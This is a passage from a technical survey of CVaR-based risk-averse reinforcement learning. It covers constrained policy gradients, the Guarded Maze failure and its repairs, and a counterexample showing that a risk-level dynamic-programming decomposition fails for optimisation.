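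A second test used α = 0.01 and batches of 200 games. The tail then holds two games, and one of them sets the threshold, so an update normally depends on a single game, as in the batch of ten. Tamar and colleagues used importance sampling to get more out of each batch. They altered the simulator to make transitions to states with poor prospects more likely. To do this, they multiplied each transition's probability by exp(−ωV), where V is the estimated future return from the next state and ω controls the size of the change. They then reweighted the games to correct for the altered probabilities. Training converged more than twice as fast. The method needs a simulator whose transition probabilities the researchers can alter, so it can't be used for most systems that learn from the real world.

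### CVaR as a limit

Tamar and colleagues maximised CVaR alone. Two papers that appeared within months also included the average. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) optimised the average with CVaR as a constraint, and Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, optimised the average and CVaR together. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) gave the fullest treatment in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. They minimise the average cost of a policy while keeping the CVaR of a cost below a limit. In terms of returns, this means maximising the average of R while keeping the CVaR of J at or above b. J can be the same return as R or a separate measure, such as damage with its sign reversed.

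Their algorithm turns the constraint into a price, using a standard technique called the Lagrangian. It combines the two parts into one expression:

L = E[R] + λ ( y − E[(y − J)⁺]/α − b ).

The part in brackets is the CVaR formula minus the limit. The Lagrange multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, is the penalty for missing the limit by one unit. After each batch of N trajectories, the algorithm updates the policy θ and the threshold y to raise L, and updates λ to lower L.

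The threshold y rises if the share of trajectories at or below it is less than α, and falls if the share is greater. Over many batches, y settles at the α-quantile.

The policy update weights every trajectory by the usual R/N. For a trajectory with J at or below y, it adds λ(J − y)/(αN), which is λ times the trajectory's weight in the CVaR policy gradient.

If the estimated CVaR is below b, the multiplier λ rises in proportion to the shortfall. If the CVaR is above b, λ falls and can reach zero, at which point training is risk-neutral again.

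Suppose that for the batch of ten, y = 2, λ = 0.5, the limit b is 0, and J is the same as R. Exactly a fifth of the trajectories are at or below 2, so y does not change. With the mean subtracted from the ordinary part, the −20 trajectory has a weight of −2.53 − 0.5 × 11 = −8.03. The other nine keep their risk-neutral weights, so the policy still learns from the good runs. The estimated CVaR is 9 below the limit, so with a step size of 0.01, λ rises from 0.5 to 0.59, which gives the next bad run more weight.

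Chow and colleagues update all three quantities at once, but choose step sizes so that y changes fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, with the ratios between the speeds growing without bound. They can then treat y as settled when analysing the policy, and the policy as settled when analysing λ, which lets them prove convergence one quantity at a time. The end point is again only locally optimal, and the proof requires at least one policy to be strictly within the limit.

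Keeping y as a separate variable also makes the gradient estimate unbiased for a given y, because the algorithm does not re-estimate the quantile from each batch. The theorem therefore does not require the batch size to grow.

### A buyer who can wait

In Chow and colleagues' first experiment, a buyer has up to 20 steps to purchase some goods. The price starts at 1. At each step it doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35, and the buyer either accepts it or pays 0.1 to wait. Costs are discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. The researchers limited CVaR to 3 at α = 0.05. For comparison, they also trained policies with a limit on VaR, which allows the cost to reach 3 in at most 5% of runs.

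They tried each version with the policy gradient and with actor-critic methods, which learn an estimate of future costs alongside the policy and can update it at every step. When there was a limit, the actor-critic policies also received the running total of costs as an input. The table gives results from 10,000 simulated runs per policy. These are costs, so lower is better.

| Method | Limit | Mean cost | VaR | CVaR |
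|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | none | 1.18 | 4.01 | 4.46 |
| Policy gradient | CVaR | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Policy gradient | VaR | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Actor-critic | none | 1.11 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic | CVaR | 1.34 | 1.29 | 2.21 |
| Actor-critic | VaR | 1.82 | 2.30 | 4.01 |

Both methods met the CVaR limit only when trained with it. The policy gradient's mean cost was then 70% above that of its risk-neutral version, while the actor-critic's rose by only 21%. The last row shows the weakness of VaR as a target. Limiting VaR reduced it from 3.22 to 2.30, but CVaR rose from 3.33 to 4.01, because the constraint depended only on how often the cost reached 3 and not on how far it went beyond.

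The policies with a CVaR limit were also more cautious than the limit required, reaching a CVaR of about 2 when 3 was allowed. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optima and suggest combining the cautious policy with the risk-neutral one to bring the CVaR closer to the limit. A team could pick one of the two at random before each run, with the odds set so that the CVaR is exactly 3, which would lower the mean cost.

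The policies may have had much room for improvement. A buyer who accepts the opening price would apparently pay 1 with certainty, which is lower than every mean and every CVaR in the table. This assumes that the 5 in the purchase rule is a maximum price. The paper's formula makes it a minimum, but that is incompatible with mean costs near 1. The results therefore show that the constraint changes the tail in the intended direction, but they give little indication of how close the policies came to the best possible trade-off.

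### Clicks on advertisements

In the second experiment, the agent chose one of four types of advertisement on each of a user's 15 visits to a website. The simulator came from Adobe and used real data from the site of a Fortune 50 company. The return was the number of clicks, discounted by a factor of 0.98 per visit. The aim was to maximise the average return while keeping the CVaR at or above 0.12, with a stated α of 0.05.

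With the policy gradient, the constraint raised the reported CVaR from 0.037 to 0.126, while the mean fell from 0.396 to 0.287. With the actor-critic method, it raised the reported CVaR from 0 to 0.137, while the mean fell from 0.581 to 0.253. Chow and colleagues conclude that their algorithms keep worst-case revenue above the company's target.

However, the figures do not fit a 5% tail. Any user who clicks has a return of at least about 0.74. With a mean of 0.287, fewer than 40% of users can have clicked, so the worst 5% must all have a return of zero, which makes the CVaR zero too. The same reasoning applies to the other three policies. The reported values do fit an average over the worst 95% of users, which leaves out only the heaviest clickers. On that reading, the constraint made the policy rely less on a few heavy clickers, which may be useful to a company but does not protect against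 the worst cases. A policy in the experiment could have met the limit at α = 0.05 only if more than 95% of users clicked.

### When a limit fits better than an objective

A limit is the natural choice when someone outside the training process has already set the acceptable level of tail risk, such as a regulator setting capital requirements or a company setting a revenue target. Improving the tail beyond that level then has no value of its own and lowers the average return. Suppose the only requirement is a CVaR of at least 0 at α = 0.10. Between policies A and B, maximising CVaR selects B, which has an average return of 6. A policy that plays B in 79% of runs and A in the rest also meets the requirement and averages 6.21.

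Limits also suit problems in which benefit and harm have different units, such as a delivery robot's speed and the injuries it causes. To add the two together, a designer has to choose an exchange rate in advance. With a constraint, the designer sets the tolerable level of harm and the algorithm finds the rate, which is λ. This works well for pass/fail harms. Maximising the CVaR of a pass/fail score adds nothing to maximising its mean, but a limit on the CVaR caps the share of harmful runs while the algorithm maximises a separate measure of usefulness.

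The approach depends on some policy being able to meet the chosen limit. If none can, λ rises to its ceiling, and the algorithm of Chow and colleagues then doubles the ceiling and continues. A designer who doesn't know in advance what level is achievable may do better to maximise CVaR first and set the limit afterwards.

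## A maze where the CVaR policy gradient fails, and the repairs

The CVaR policy gradient learns only from the worst runs in each batch, which makes it slow and can leave it at a local optimum. It can also stop learning altogether. This happens in a small maze from *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022), even though up to half of the training runs take the route the method should learn.

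### The Guarded Maze

The maze is an 8-by-8 square with walls and a fixed target. The agent starts at a random point in the lower-left quarter and moves up, down, left or right, with a little random noise added to each move. Reaching the target earns 16 points. Each step subtracts one point, up to 32 in total, and an episode ends at the target or after 160 steps.

The shortest route crosses a guarded zone, and a longer route avoids it. A guard is present in 20% of episodes, and anyone who crosses the zone then must pay a random amount, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. The agent observes its own position but not the guard.

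The penalty for crossing the zone averages 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points, less than the penalty for the extra steps on the long path, so the short path has the better mean. At α = 0.05 the long path has the better CVaR, because the worst twentieth of short-path runs are the quarter of guarded runs with the highest penalties, which average about 76 points.

The agent can also avoid both the guard and the target, in which case its return is always −32. This strategy has a very low mean return, but its CVaR is better than that of the short path. A learner that starts out mostly taking the short path can therefore raise its CVaR by learning this strategy instead. The table shows test results for three training methods. The last, CeSoR, is the repair that Greenberg and colleagues propose.

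| Training method | Learned behaviour | Mean | CVaR (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | Takes the short path | 4 | −63 |
| CVaR policy gradient | Reaches neither guard nor target | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | Takes the long path | 2 | −7 |

### Blindness to success

Each method trained for 250 updates on batches of 400 episodes. The CVaR policy gradient used the worst 5% of each batch, which is 20 episodes. At the start, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short path and about 10% by the long path. The worst episodes included large payments to the guard, so the updates made the short path less likely. The share of episodes that took the long path then rose to about 50% around the 15th batch.

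None of these long-path episodes entered the worst 5%, so none affected an update. After about ten updates, none of the worst 20 episodes in most batches reached the guard or the target. Each returned −32, so the threshold was also −32 and every weight in the CVaR update was zero.

The policy still drifted for a while, because the optimiser (Adam) carries part of each update into later ones, and the earlier updates had favoured going nowhere. By the 30th batch, as many as 90% of episodes returned −32. Greenberg and colleagues named this failure "blindness to success".

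Starting from a risk-neutral policy, as Tamar and colleagues did in Tetris, does not help here. Risk-neutral training teaches the short path, and a policy that always takes the short path has no long-path episodes to learn from.

### Tail barriers

Greenberg and colleagues call the mathematical cause a tail barrier. A policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst fraction β of its outcomes all have the same return. In the maze, β reached 0.9.

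Suppose that β is larger than α. Every trajectory in the tail then has a return exactly at the threshold, so the gradient vanishes, as it did in the maze. The CVaR is also flat at this point, because a very small change to the policy can move a few trajectories out of the barrier, but enough remain to fill the worst fraction α. This differs from the earlier example, where policy A was at a local peak and small changes made the CVaR worse. The convergence theorem of Tamar and colleagues does not cover the flat case because it assumes continuous returns.

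The learner estimates the threshold from a batch, so it could escape the barrier by luck. If fewer than αN of the N trajectories fall in the barrier, the sample threshold lies above the barrier and the gradient is no longer zero. With α = 0.05 and N = 400, an escape requires fewer than 20 barrier trajectories, but the expected number is 100 if β = 0.25.

Greenberg and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that this happens at least once in n updates:

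P(escape) ≤ n × exp(−2N(β − α)²).

With the values above and a million updates, the probability is below 10⁻⁷. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample proportion differs from the true proportion, to limit the chance of escape in one batch. If a batch does not escape, its gradient is zero and the policy stays the same, so the next batch has the same chance of escape. Adding these chances over n batches gives the factor n.

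A larger batch makes escape less likely because N is in the exponent, even though more data normally helps a learner. But the bound is weak for barriers only slightly wider than α. With β = 0.10 and the same α and N, it exceeds 1 after eight updates and so no longer limits the probability of escape.

### How CeSoR works

A run can go badly because conditions were bad or because the agent acted badly, and the CVaR policy gradient selects for both. Greenberg and colleagues wanted to train the agent on bad conditions with the whole range of actions, including the successful ones. Their algorithm, the Cross-entropy Soft-Risk method (CeSoR), adds two components to the CVaR policy gradient.

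The first component is a gradual risk level, a device that researchers have also used in training language models. The policy update uses the worst fraction α′ of the batch, where at update m out of M

α′ = max( α, 1 − (1 − α) m / (0.8M) ).

In the maze, α′ is 1 at the start of training, 0.525 at update 100 and 0.05 from update 200 onwards. While α′ is close to 1, almost no barrier is wide enough to exclude the successful runs from the gradient.

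The other component is a sampler that makes dangerous conditions more frequent. It adjusts the probability that a guard is present, originally 0.2, and the mean payment, originally 32. For each batch, CeSoR draws the conditions for 80 episodes from the original distribution and for 320 from the sampler's current one. It then corrects for the altered conditions with importance weights. If the sampler has raised the guard's probability to 0.5 and left the mean payment unchanged, an episode with a guard has a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and one without has a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

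CeSoR updates the sampler's guard probability and mean payment to weighted averages of the conditions in episodes with returns at or below a cut-off. The cut-off is the higher of two returns, the 5% quantile of the 80 original episodes and the 20% quantile of the 320 altered ones. This is a version of the cross-entropy method, which approaches a rare event in stages. As the altered episodes become more dangerous, their 20% quantile falls until it reaches the original 5% quantile.

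The 80 original episodes also keep the learner exposed to every kind of condition. This matters because the most dangerous conditions can change as the policy improves.

In the last fifth of training, when α′ equals α, the sampler mainly reduces noise. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if every episode came from the α-tail, and the learner knew the threshold exactly, the variance of the gradient estimate would be at most α times its usual value. At α = 0.05, that is at least a 20-fold reduction. The real gain is smaller because the sampler cannot reproduce the tail exactly. For example, an exponential distribution with a high mean still produces some small payments.

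### Why each component fails alone

Greenberg and colleagues also trained agents with only one of the two components. The agent with the sampler but no gradual risk level met more guards, but it still learned only from its worst episodes. Like the CVaR policy gradient, it therefore didn't learn from episodes that took the long path.

With the gradual risk level but no sampler, the long-path episodes did reach the optimiser. But early in training the objective was close to the plain average, under which the short path is better, so the agent learned that path. By the time the risk level had fallen far enough to penalise the short path, the agent no longer tried the long one and so could not learn it.

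With both components, the agent's training included successful runs on the long path while the guard was often present and expensive, so it learned to take that path. The guard then stopped affecting its returns, and the sampler gradually moved back towards the original distribution.

Greenberg and colleagues say that the sampler preserves risk aversion while α′ is high. With exact weights, however, the expected update would be the same however the conditions were drawn, so at α′ = 1 it would still be risk-neutral. The risk aversion probably arises because the implementation clips the weights to between 1/5 and 5. Suppose the sampler raises the guard's probability from 0.2 to 0.9. An episode without a guard should then have a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8, but clipping reduces it to 5. As a result, the guard is present in about 29% of episodes after weighting instead of 20%, and the average penalty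 for crossing rises from 6.4 to 9.1. The long path's mean is only about 2 points worse than the short path's, so this increase makes the long path better on average. If this explanation is right, the method's success in the maze depends partly on a setting that Greenberg and colleagues introduced for numerical stability.

### A driving task where training on CVaR made the tail worse

In the second experiment, the agent drives behind an erratic leader for 30 seconds. It has to stay close without colliding, and it sees the leader's position and speed with a delay of 0.7 seconds. Every 1.5 seconds the leader randomly drives straight, accelerates, decelerates, changes lane or brakes hard. Hard braking has a probability of 0.002 each time, so it occurs in about 4% of episodes. The sampler controls the probabilities of all five actions.

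Greenberg and colleagues set α = 0.01, so the tail of a 400-episode batch contains four episodes, and at most three of them contribute to a CVaR update.

The CVaR policy gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy. Its policy kept too far behind the leader and had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral policy, even though the risk-neutral policy sometimes crashed. A team that chose this method for safety would have got a worse tail than a team that ignored tail risk during training. They could not have discovered this from the objective and would have had to train both policies and measure the CVaR of each.

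CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines'. Its policy kept a safer distance than the risk-neutral one, used the accelerator and brake less often, and avoided the rare accidents. The sampler made turns and hard braking more common, and for most of training its episodes' average return was close to the 1% CVaR under the original conditions. The sampler's final settings are also useful for evaluation, because they describe the conditions that lead to the worst returns.

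### Allocating servers

In the third task, the agent chooses how many servers, between 3 and 10, handle user requests during a one-hour episode. It can add or remove one server per minute, and a new server takes two minutes to start. The cost combines the users' waiting time with the price of the servers. Requests normally arrive at three per second, and each server handles about one per second. On average once in 72 episodes, a sudden event doubles the arrival rate, which then returns to normal over several minutes. At α = 0.01, the tail therefore consists largely of episodes with such an event.

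The CVaR policy gradient learned to run eight servers at all times. The risk-neutral policy normally ran four, the minimum that can keep up with ordinary demand, and added more during peaks. CeSoR normally ran five and also added more when needed. Its CVaR cost was 44% lower than the risk-neutral policy's and 17% lower than the CVaR policy gradient's. Its mean cost was only 7% higher than the risk-neutral policy's.

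These percentages imply that the CVaR policy gradient did improve the tail here, with a CVaR cost about a third lower than the risk-neutral policy's but a mean cost about 60% higher. Always running eight servers is a crude way to prepare for a peak, and CeSoR found a policy that was better on both measures.

In both the driving and server tasks, the versions with only one component did worse than the full algorithm on the mean and the CVaR. But Greenberg and colleagues show the spread of returns over test episodes, not over repeated training runs, so their results give little information about what Chan and colleagues call risk across runs. The failure in the maze has stronger support, because the theorem explains it.

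### The need to control the training environment

The sampler works only if the trainers can control some of the conditions in which the agent learns. They also need to know the original probabilities of those conditions, since the weights depend on them, and to choose a family of distributions for the sampler to search. This is easy in most simulators and sometimes possible outside them. Greenberg and colleagues give the example of a company that can choose to collect more driving data at dangerous hours.

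The choice of family can limit the sampler. In the server task, the ideal training episode usually contained exactly one peak. The sampler could control only the average frequency of peaks, so it could not make single peaks common without also producing episodes with several. The sampler still helped, but this was the only task in which performance depended on the fraction of episodes used to update it. Raising that fraction from 20% to 30% made the sampler fail.

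The sampler cannot make the worst outcomes more common if they come from something the trainers cannot control, such as how pedestrians behave on a real street. Other researchers therefore looked for ways to learn more from ordinary training runs.

### Reweighting rewards and mixing policies

*Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient* (Kim and Min, 2024) replaces the division between tail runs and discarded runs with a prediction. The method learns the probability that a run will end in the tail, given its current state and the reward collected so far, and multiplies each step's reward by that probability. For example, a reward of 2 counts as 0.6 if 30% of runs from that point end in the tail.

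An ordinary risk-neutral algorithm can train on the reweighted rewards, using every run in the batch. The method needs no control over the environment, but errors in the prediction directly cause errors in the rewards. *Predictive CVaR Q-learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) extends the idea to Q-learning, which learns the value of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly.

In *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024), Luo, Pan and colleagues instead build the risk-averse policy by combining a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one. The risk-neutral part can learn the basic skills from all the data, so the adjustable part only has to learn where to be cautious.

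This suits a driver who should slow down near a school but otherwise drive normally. It is less suitable when caution requires a different strategy from start to finish. Luo, Pan and colleagues limit their claims to problems that call for risk-averse behaviour in only some states.

### Capping returns

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every trajectory but limits how much a good one can count. The method follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For a fixed threshold y, maximising y − E[(y − R)⁺]/α is the same as maximising the average of min(R, y), because min(R, y) = y − (y − R)⁺. The learner can therefore replace every return above y with y and maximise the ordinary average.

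Return capping sets y to the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy. This is usually well above the current tail, so trajectories better than the current tail can still earn more than those in it. If y were instead the α-quantile of the current batch, the result would be the CVaR gradient, apart from a constant factor and the choice of baseline.

The batch of ten from the previous section shows the effect. Its returns were 12, 11, 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 5, 2 and −20, and at α = 0.2 only the −20 trajectory contributed to the CVaR update. With a cap of 8, the first six trajectories count as 8 and the mean of the capped returns is 4.2. Subtracting this mean and dividing by ten gives the six best trajectories a weight of 0.38 each, the next two 0.28 and 0.08, and the last two −0.22 and −2.42. The update now reinforces the good runs, but it gives a return of 12 the same weight as a return of 8.

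In the Guarded Maze, capping returns at 0 would lower a long-path run's return from 2 to 0 and leave the return of a run that went nowhere at −32. The learner could therefore distinguish the two no matter how many runs fell in the barrier.

The right cap is hard to choose because it depends on the policy the learner is trying to find. If the cap is at or below the barrier, every capped return is the same and the gradient vanishes again. If it is above every return, the method becomes risk-neutral training. Mead and colleagues report significant improvements over the CVaR policy gradient in several environments, but found that results in some of them were sensitive to the minimum value allowed for the cap.

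### Adding a quantile gradient

The method of Luo and Delage uses the fact that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α. They maximise

(1 − ω) CVaR + ω × (average of the quantiles between 0 and α),

where ω is between 0 and 1. The two terms are equal, so the objective is still CVaR. The benefit comes from estimating their gradients differently. The CVaR term uses the ordinary CVaR policy gradient, while the quantile term allows the learner to use all its data.

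For the quantile term, a neural network learns to predict ten quantiles of the future return from each state. At the start of each run, the algorithm picks a random quantile level between 0 and α and uses the predicted return at that level as a target. After each step, it subtracts the reward from the target and finds the lowest quantile level in the new state whose predicted return meets the remaining target.

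Suppose the target is −10 and the first step gives a reward of −1. Ignoring discounting, the remaining target is −9. If the predicted 20% quantile in the new state is −9 and all the lower quantiles are below −9, the level becomes 0.20. The agent is now in a worse position and needs a somewhat luckier outcome to meet its original target.

The algorithm then compares the outcome that followed each action with the prediction. In the simplest version, at a quantile level of 0.20, an action scores +0.20 if the outcome was above the prediction and −0.80 if it was below. Every action in every run gets a score, so successful runs can reinforce the actions that produced them.

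Luo and Delage do not know whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point. They can reduce ω to zero during training, so that the final phase is the ordinary CVaR policy gradient, with the same convergence properties. The quantile term then mainly helps the learner get past the early phase, when the CVaR gradient may be zero. CeSoR's gradual risk level has a similar purpose but temporarily changes the objective.

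### Comparing the repairs

Luo and Delage compared their method with the CVaR policy gradient, predictive reweighting, policy mixing and return capping. They left out CeSoR because it requires control over the environment. They used only 20 trajectories per update and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

They modified three environments so that risk-averse behaviour would be easy to recognise:

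- In a maze based on the Guarded Maze, each step costs one point and the goal earns 10. The short path crosses a cell that adds normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30. They used α = 0.1.
- In LunarLander, the agent has to land a spacecraft. Landing on the right half of the ground adds noise with a standard deviation of 100, so a risk-averse agent should land on the left. They used α = 0.2.
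- In InvertedPendulum, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns one point per step for up to 300 steps. Each step spent to the right of position 0.01 adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. They again used α = 0.2.

Luo and Delage plot learning curves for each method, which the table summarises.

| Method | Maze | LunarLander | InvertedPendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR policy gradient | Failed to learn | Learned more slowly than return capping | Learned slowly, but avoided the noise well |
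| Predictive reweighting | Improved at first, then failed | Failed to learn | High return, but did not reliably avoid the noise |
| Policy mixing | Not tested | Slightly better than the CVaR policy gradient | Faster than the CVaR policy gradient, slower than the rest |
| Return capping | High return, but not the long path on every seed | High return, but did not reliably land on the left | High return, but did not reliably avoid the noise |
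| Added quantile gradient | Quickly settled on the long path | Landed on the left almost every time, with the best CVaR | High return and CVaR, and avoided the noise |

The maze results confirm the failure that Greenberg and colleagues found, this time with neural-network policies and ten seeds. The CVaR policy gradient does not always fail, however. In InvertedPendulum, it learned to avoid the noise without any repair. Predictive reweighting and return capping both earned high average returns there without reliably avoiding the noise, so average return was a poor guide to risk aversion.

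The added quantile gradient did best in all three environments, but the comparison may favour it. Luo and Delage designed both the method and the tests, and they ran some of the competing methods differently from the original papers. Mead and colleagues reused data from earlier policies, which Luo and Delage did not allow, and the original tests of policy mixing used more trajectories per update. However, Luo and Delage also helped return capping by giving it the correct cap in the maze, which a learner would not normally know, and by choosing its cap from four candidates in the other two environments.

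The noise in LunarLander and InvertedPendulum has a mean of zero, so an agent can avoid it with little or no loss of average return. Success in these environments shows that a method can find the less variable of two options with roughly equal average returns. The Guarded Maze is a harder test in this respect, because the agent has to take the long path, which has a lower average return, to reduce tail risk.

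## Dynamic programming for CVaR: a two-state example where evaluation works and optimisation fails

The training methods in the last two sections adjust a policy gradually, so they can stop at a local optimum or leave the policy unchanged. Dynamic programming avoids this problem for average returns. It finds the best action in each state at the last step, then works backwards using the values it has already computed. If the transition probabilities are known, this gives the best policy overall. Extending the method to CVaR is harder than it looks, and one extension that researchers widely adopted after 2015 turned out to be wrong.

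### Why the best action depends on the past

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so reward that an agent has already collected adds the same constant to the value of every option and cannot change which option is best. Dynamic programming relies on this because it chooses an action for each state without knowing how the agent got there. The static CVaR of a sum, however, is generally not the sum of the CVaRs.

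Suppose a run has two steps. In the first, the agent loses 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise gets nothing. In the second, it chooses between policies A and B from the first section, now treated as single actions. A returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −50 with probability 0.05, and B always returns 6. The agent is in the same state at the second step whether or not it lost the 100, but its choice can depend on the loss, so there are four possible plans.

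| Action after losing 100 | Action after losing nothing | CVaR of the total (α = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | −43.5 |
| B | B | −44 |
| A | A | −70 |
| B | A | −70.5 |

The best plan is to choose the gamble, A, after a loss and the safe action, B, otherwise. A run that has lost 100 is in the worst tenth whatever the agent does next. CVaR is the average within that tail, so A is better there because its mean is 7 rather than 6. For a run that has lost nothing, B is better because only A could add a −50 to the tail.

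A policy that depends only on the current state cannot distinguish the two cases, so it can reach −44 at best. The difference is small here, but the limitation applies beyond this example. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out that most policy gradient methods for CVaR search only among such policies.

### Plans that look wrong later

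If the agent loses 100 and then replans by computing the CVaR of the remaining step at α = 0.10, A scores −20 and B scores 6. The agent would therefore switch to B, although the best plan at the start called for A. This reversal, called time inconsistency, arises even though both calculations are correct, because the first covers the worst tenth of all runs and the second covers the worst tenth of runs that begin with a loss. An agent that replans at every step with the same α will therefore not follow the plan with the best static CVaR.

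Nested CVaR removes the inconsistency by changing the objective. It computes the CVaR of the last step, treats the result as a certain reward, and applies CVaR again one step earlier. In the example, A is worth −20 in the second step under this objective, so B is the better choice in both cases, and the value at the start is −44. The plan with the best static CVaR has a lower nested value, −57, because choosing A after the loss counts as −120.

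Dynamic programming works directly for nested CVaR, but the result can be far from the static CVaR of the total return. For three independent rounds of policy A at α = 0.10, the static CVaR of the total is about −34, as calculated in the first section. The nested CVaR is −20 per round, or −60 in total. In the dual form, the adversary can multiply probabilities by ten in every round, which raises the probability of three losses in a row from one in 8,000 to one in eight. Muni and colleagues note that nested objectives are harder to interpret and often produce overly conservative policies. Someone who wants to improve the worst tenth of complete runs needs the static version.

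### Planning with a budget

Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 how to apply dynamic programming to static CVaR. Their method starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with the best policy inside it:

best CVaR = max over y of { y − (1/α) × min over policies of E[(y − R)⁺] }.

For a fixed threshold y, the task is to minimise an ordinary average, the expected amount by which the return R falls short of y. The agent only needs to know its state and how much more reward it needs to reach y. Wang and colleagues, who give a version for runs of fixed length, call the reward still needed the budget b. It starts at y, and each reward r changes it to b − r. Any positive budget left at the end is the shortfall.

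The planner can now work backwards over pairs of state and budget. After the last step, the value is V(s, b) = b⁺. At every earlier step, it is

V(s, b) = min over actions of the average of V(s′, b − r),

where s′ is the next state. This is exact, and the best policy needs no other information about the past. The planner then tries different values of y and keeps the best one.

In the two-step example, the best threshold is y = 6. After a loss of 100 the budget is 106, and the expected shortfall is 99 with A and 100 with B, so the planner chooses A. After no loss the budget is 6, and the expected shortfall is 2.8 with A and 0 with B, so it chooses B. The overall expected shortfall is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, which gives a CVaR of 6 − 4.95/0.10 = −43.5, as in the table.

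The threshold search can have several peaks. In this example, a lower peak occurs at y = 10, where the planner chooses A in both cases and the formula gives −70. The planner therefore has to try the whole range of thresholds.

The main drawback is the size of the table, because the budget can take any value in a continuous range. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Shen and colleagues, 2022) makes the table finite by rounding each reward up to a multiple of some small η. If a run has T steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the budget has about T/η possible values, and rounding changes the return by at most Tη. With 100 steps and η = 0.01, the return is off by at most one point, but each state needs 10,000 entries, so the table for a problem with 100 states has a million.

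In return, a planner that has filled in the table for all budgets can use it for every risk level. The expected shortfall does not depend on α, which enters only in the final search over y, so finding the best policy for α = 0.01 and then for α = 0.5 means repeating only that search.

### Tracking the risk level instead

In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed tracking a risk level as the extra number instead of a budget. The risk level always lies between 0 and 1, while budgets depend on the scale of the rewards and may have a very wide range.

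It starts from the dual form, in which an adversary can make outcomes up to 1/α times as likely as they were. In a sequential problem, the adversary can spread this allowance over the steps. Suppose α = 0.10, so that the allowance is a factor of ten. If the adversary makes one state four times as likely, only a factor of 2.5 remains for the rest of the run, which corresponds to CVaR at a risk level of 0.4. In general, a state that the adversary makes ξ times as likely has a new risk level of αξ. The CVaR at the start is then

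min over ξ of the sum over next states s′ of p(s′) × ξ(s′) × (CVaR from s′ at level αξ(s′)),

where p(s′) is the original probability of s′ and the altered probabilities p(s′)ξ(s′) must add up to one.

This also makes precise the first section's link between CVaR and the worst-case transition probabilities studied in robust MDPs. The adversary's factors along any trajectory must multiply to at most 1/α. At α = 0.05, the adversary can apply a factor of 20 to one transition or about 1.35 to each of ten. Therefore, if every true transition probability in a ten-step run is at most 35% higher than its estimate, the policy's true average return is at least its estimated CVaR. Standard robust MDPs, like nested CVaR, limit the adversary separately in each state, which makes them easier to solve.

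Ni and Lai (2024), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study CVaR when the estimated probabilities may be wrong. If the true probability of any trajectory can be up to K times its estimate, the worst possible CVaR at α equals the estimated CVaR at α/K. Ni and Lai state this result for errors of up to a factor of K in each transition probability, but these errors multiply over a trajectory. With K = 1.1 and ten steps, a trajectory's probability can be off by a factor of 2.6. For α = 0.05, the safe choice is therefore the estimated CVaR at 0.019. Their formula suggests using 0.045, which may be too optimistic.

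For planning, Chow, Tamar and colleagues worked backwards over pairs of state and risk level, choosing the best action for each pair. They claimed that this method finds the policy with the best static CVaR, apart from errors due to rounding the risk level.

### The counterexample

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, disproved the claim with a problem that contains a single decision. The risk level is α = 0.5. A run starts in state 1 or state 2, each with probability 0.5, and ends after one action:

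- In state 1, the risky action returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The safe action returns 0.
- In state 2, the only action returns 10.

With the risky action, the return is −50 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3. The worst half consists of all the −50s, with 10s making up the remaining 0.3 of probability, so the true CVaR is (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. With the safe action, half the runs return 0 and half return 10, so the true CVaR is 0. Choosing between the two actions at random cannot do better than the safe action, so the best achievable CVaR is 0.

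In the risk-level method, an adversary gives state 1 probability ζ. With α = 0.5 the adversary can double any probability, so ζ can be anything from 0 to 1. The tracked risk level is ζ in state 1 and 1 − ζ in state 2. At ζ = 0.6, the worst 60% of the risky action's outcomes are the 40% at −50 and another 20% at 100, which average 0. Weighting the two states' values by ζ and 1 − ζ gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The table shows the same calculation for other values of ζ.

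| ζ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action | 10 | −2 | −14 | 4 | 22 | 40 | −14 |
| Safe action | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Better action at each ζ | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 22 | 40 | 4 |

The first two rows evaluate fixed policies. Their minima, −14 and 0, are the true CVaRs, so the decomposition works for evaluation. Hau and colleagues prove this in general. The proof splits the adversary's choice into how much probability to give each state and how to distribute that probability among the outcomes there. Once the state probabilities are fixed, the adversary's choices in different states are independent, and each is an ordinary CVaR problem at the new risk level.

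The last row is the optimisation method, and it gives 4, which no policy can achieve.

### Where the error enters

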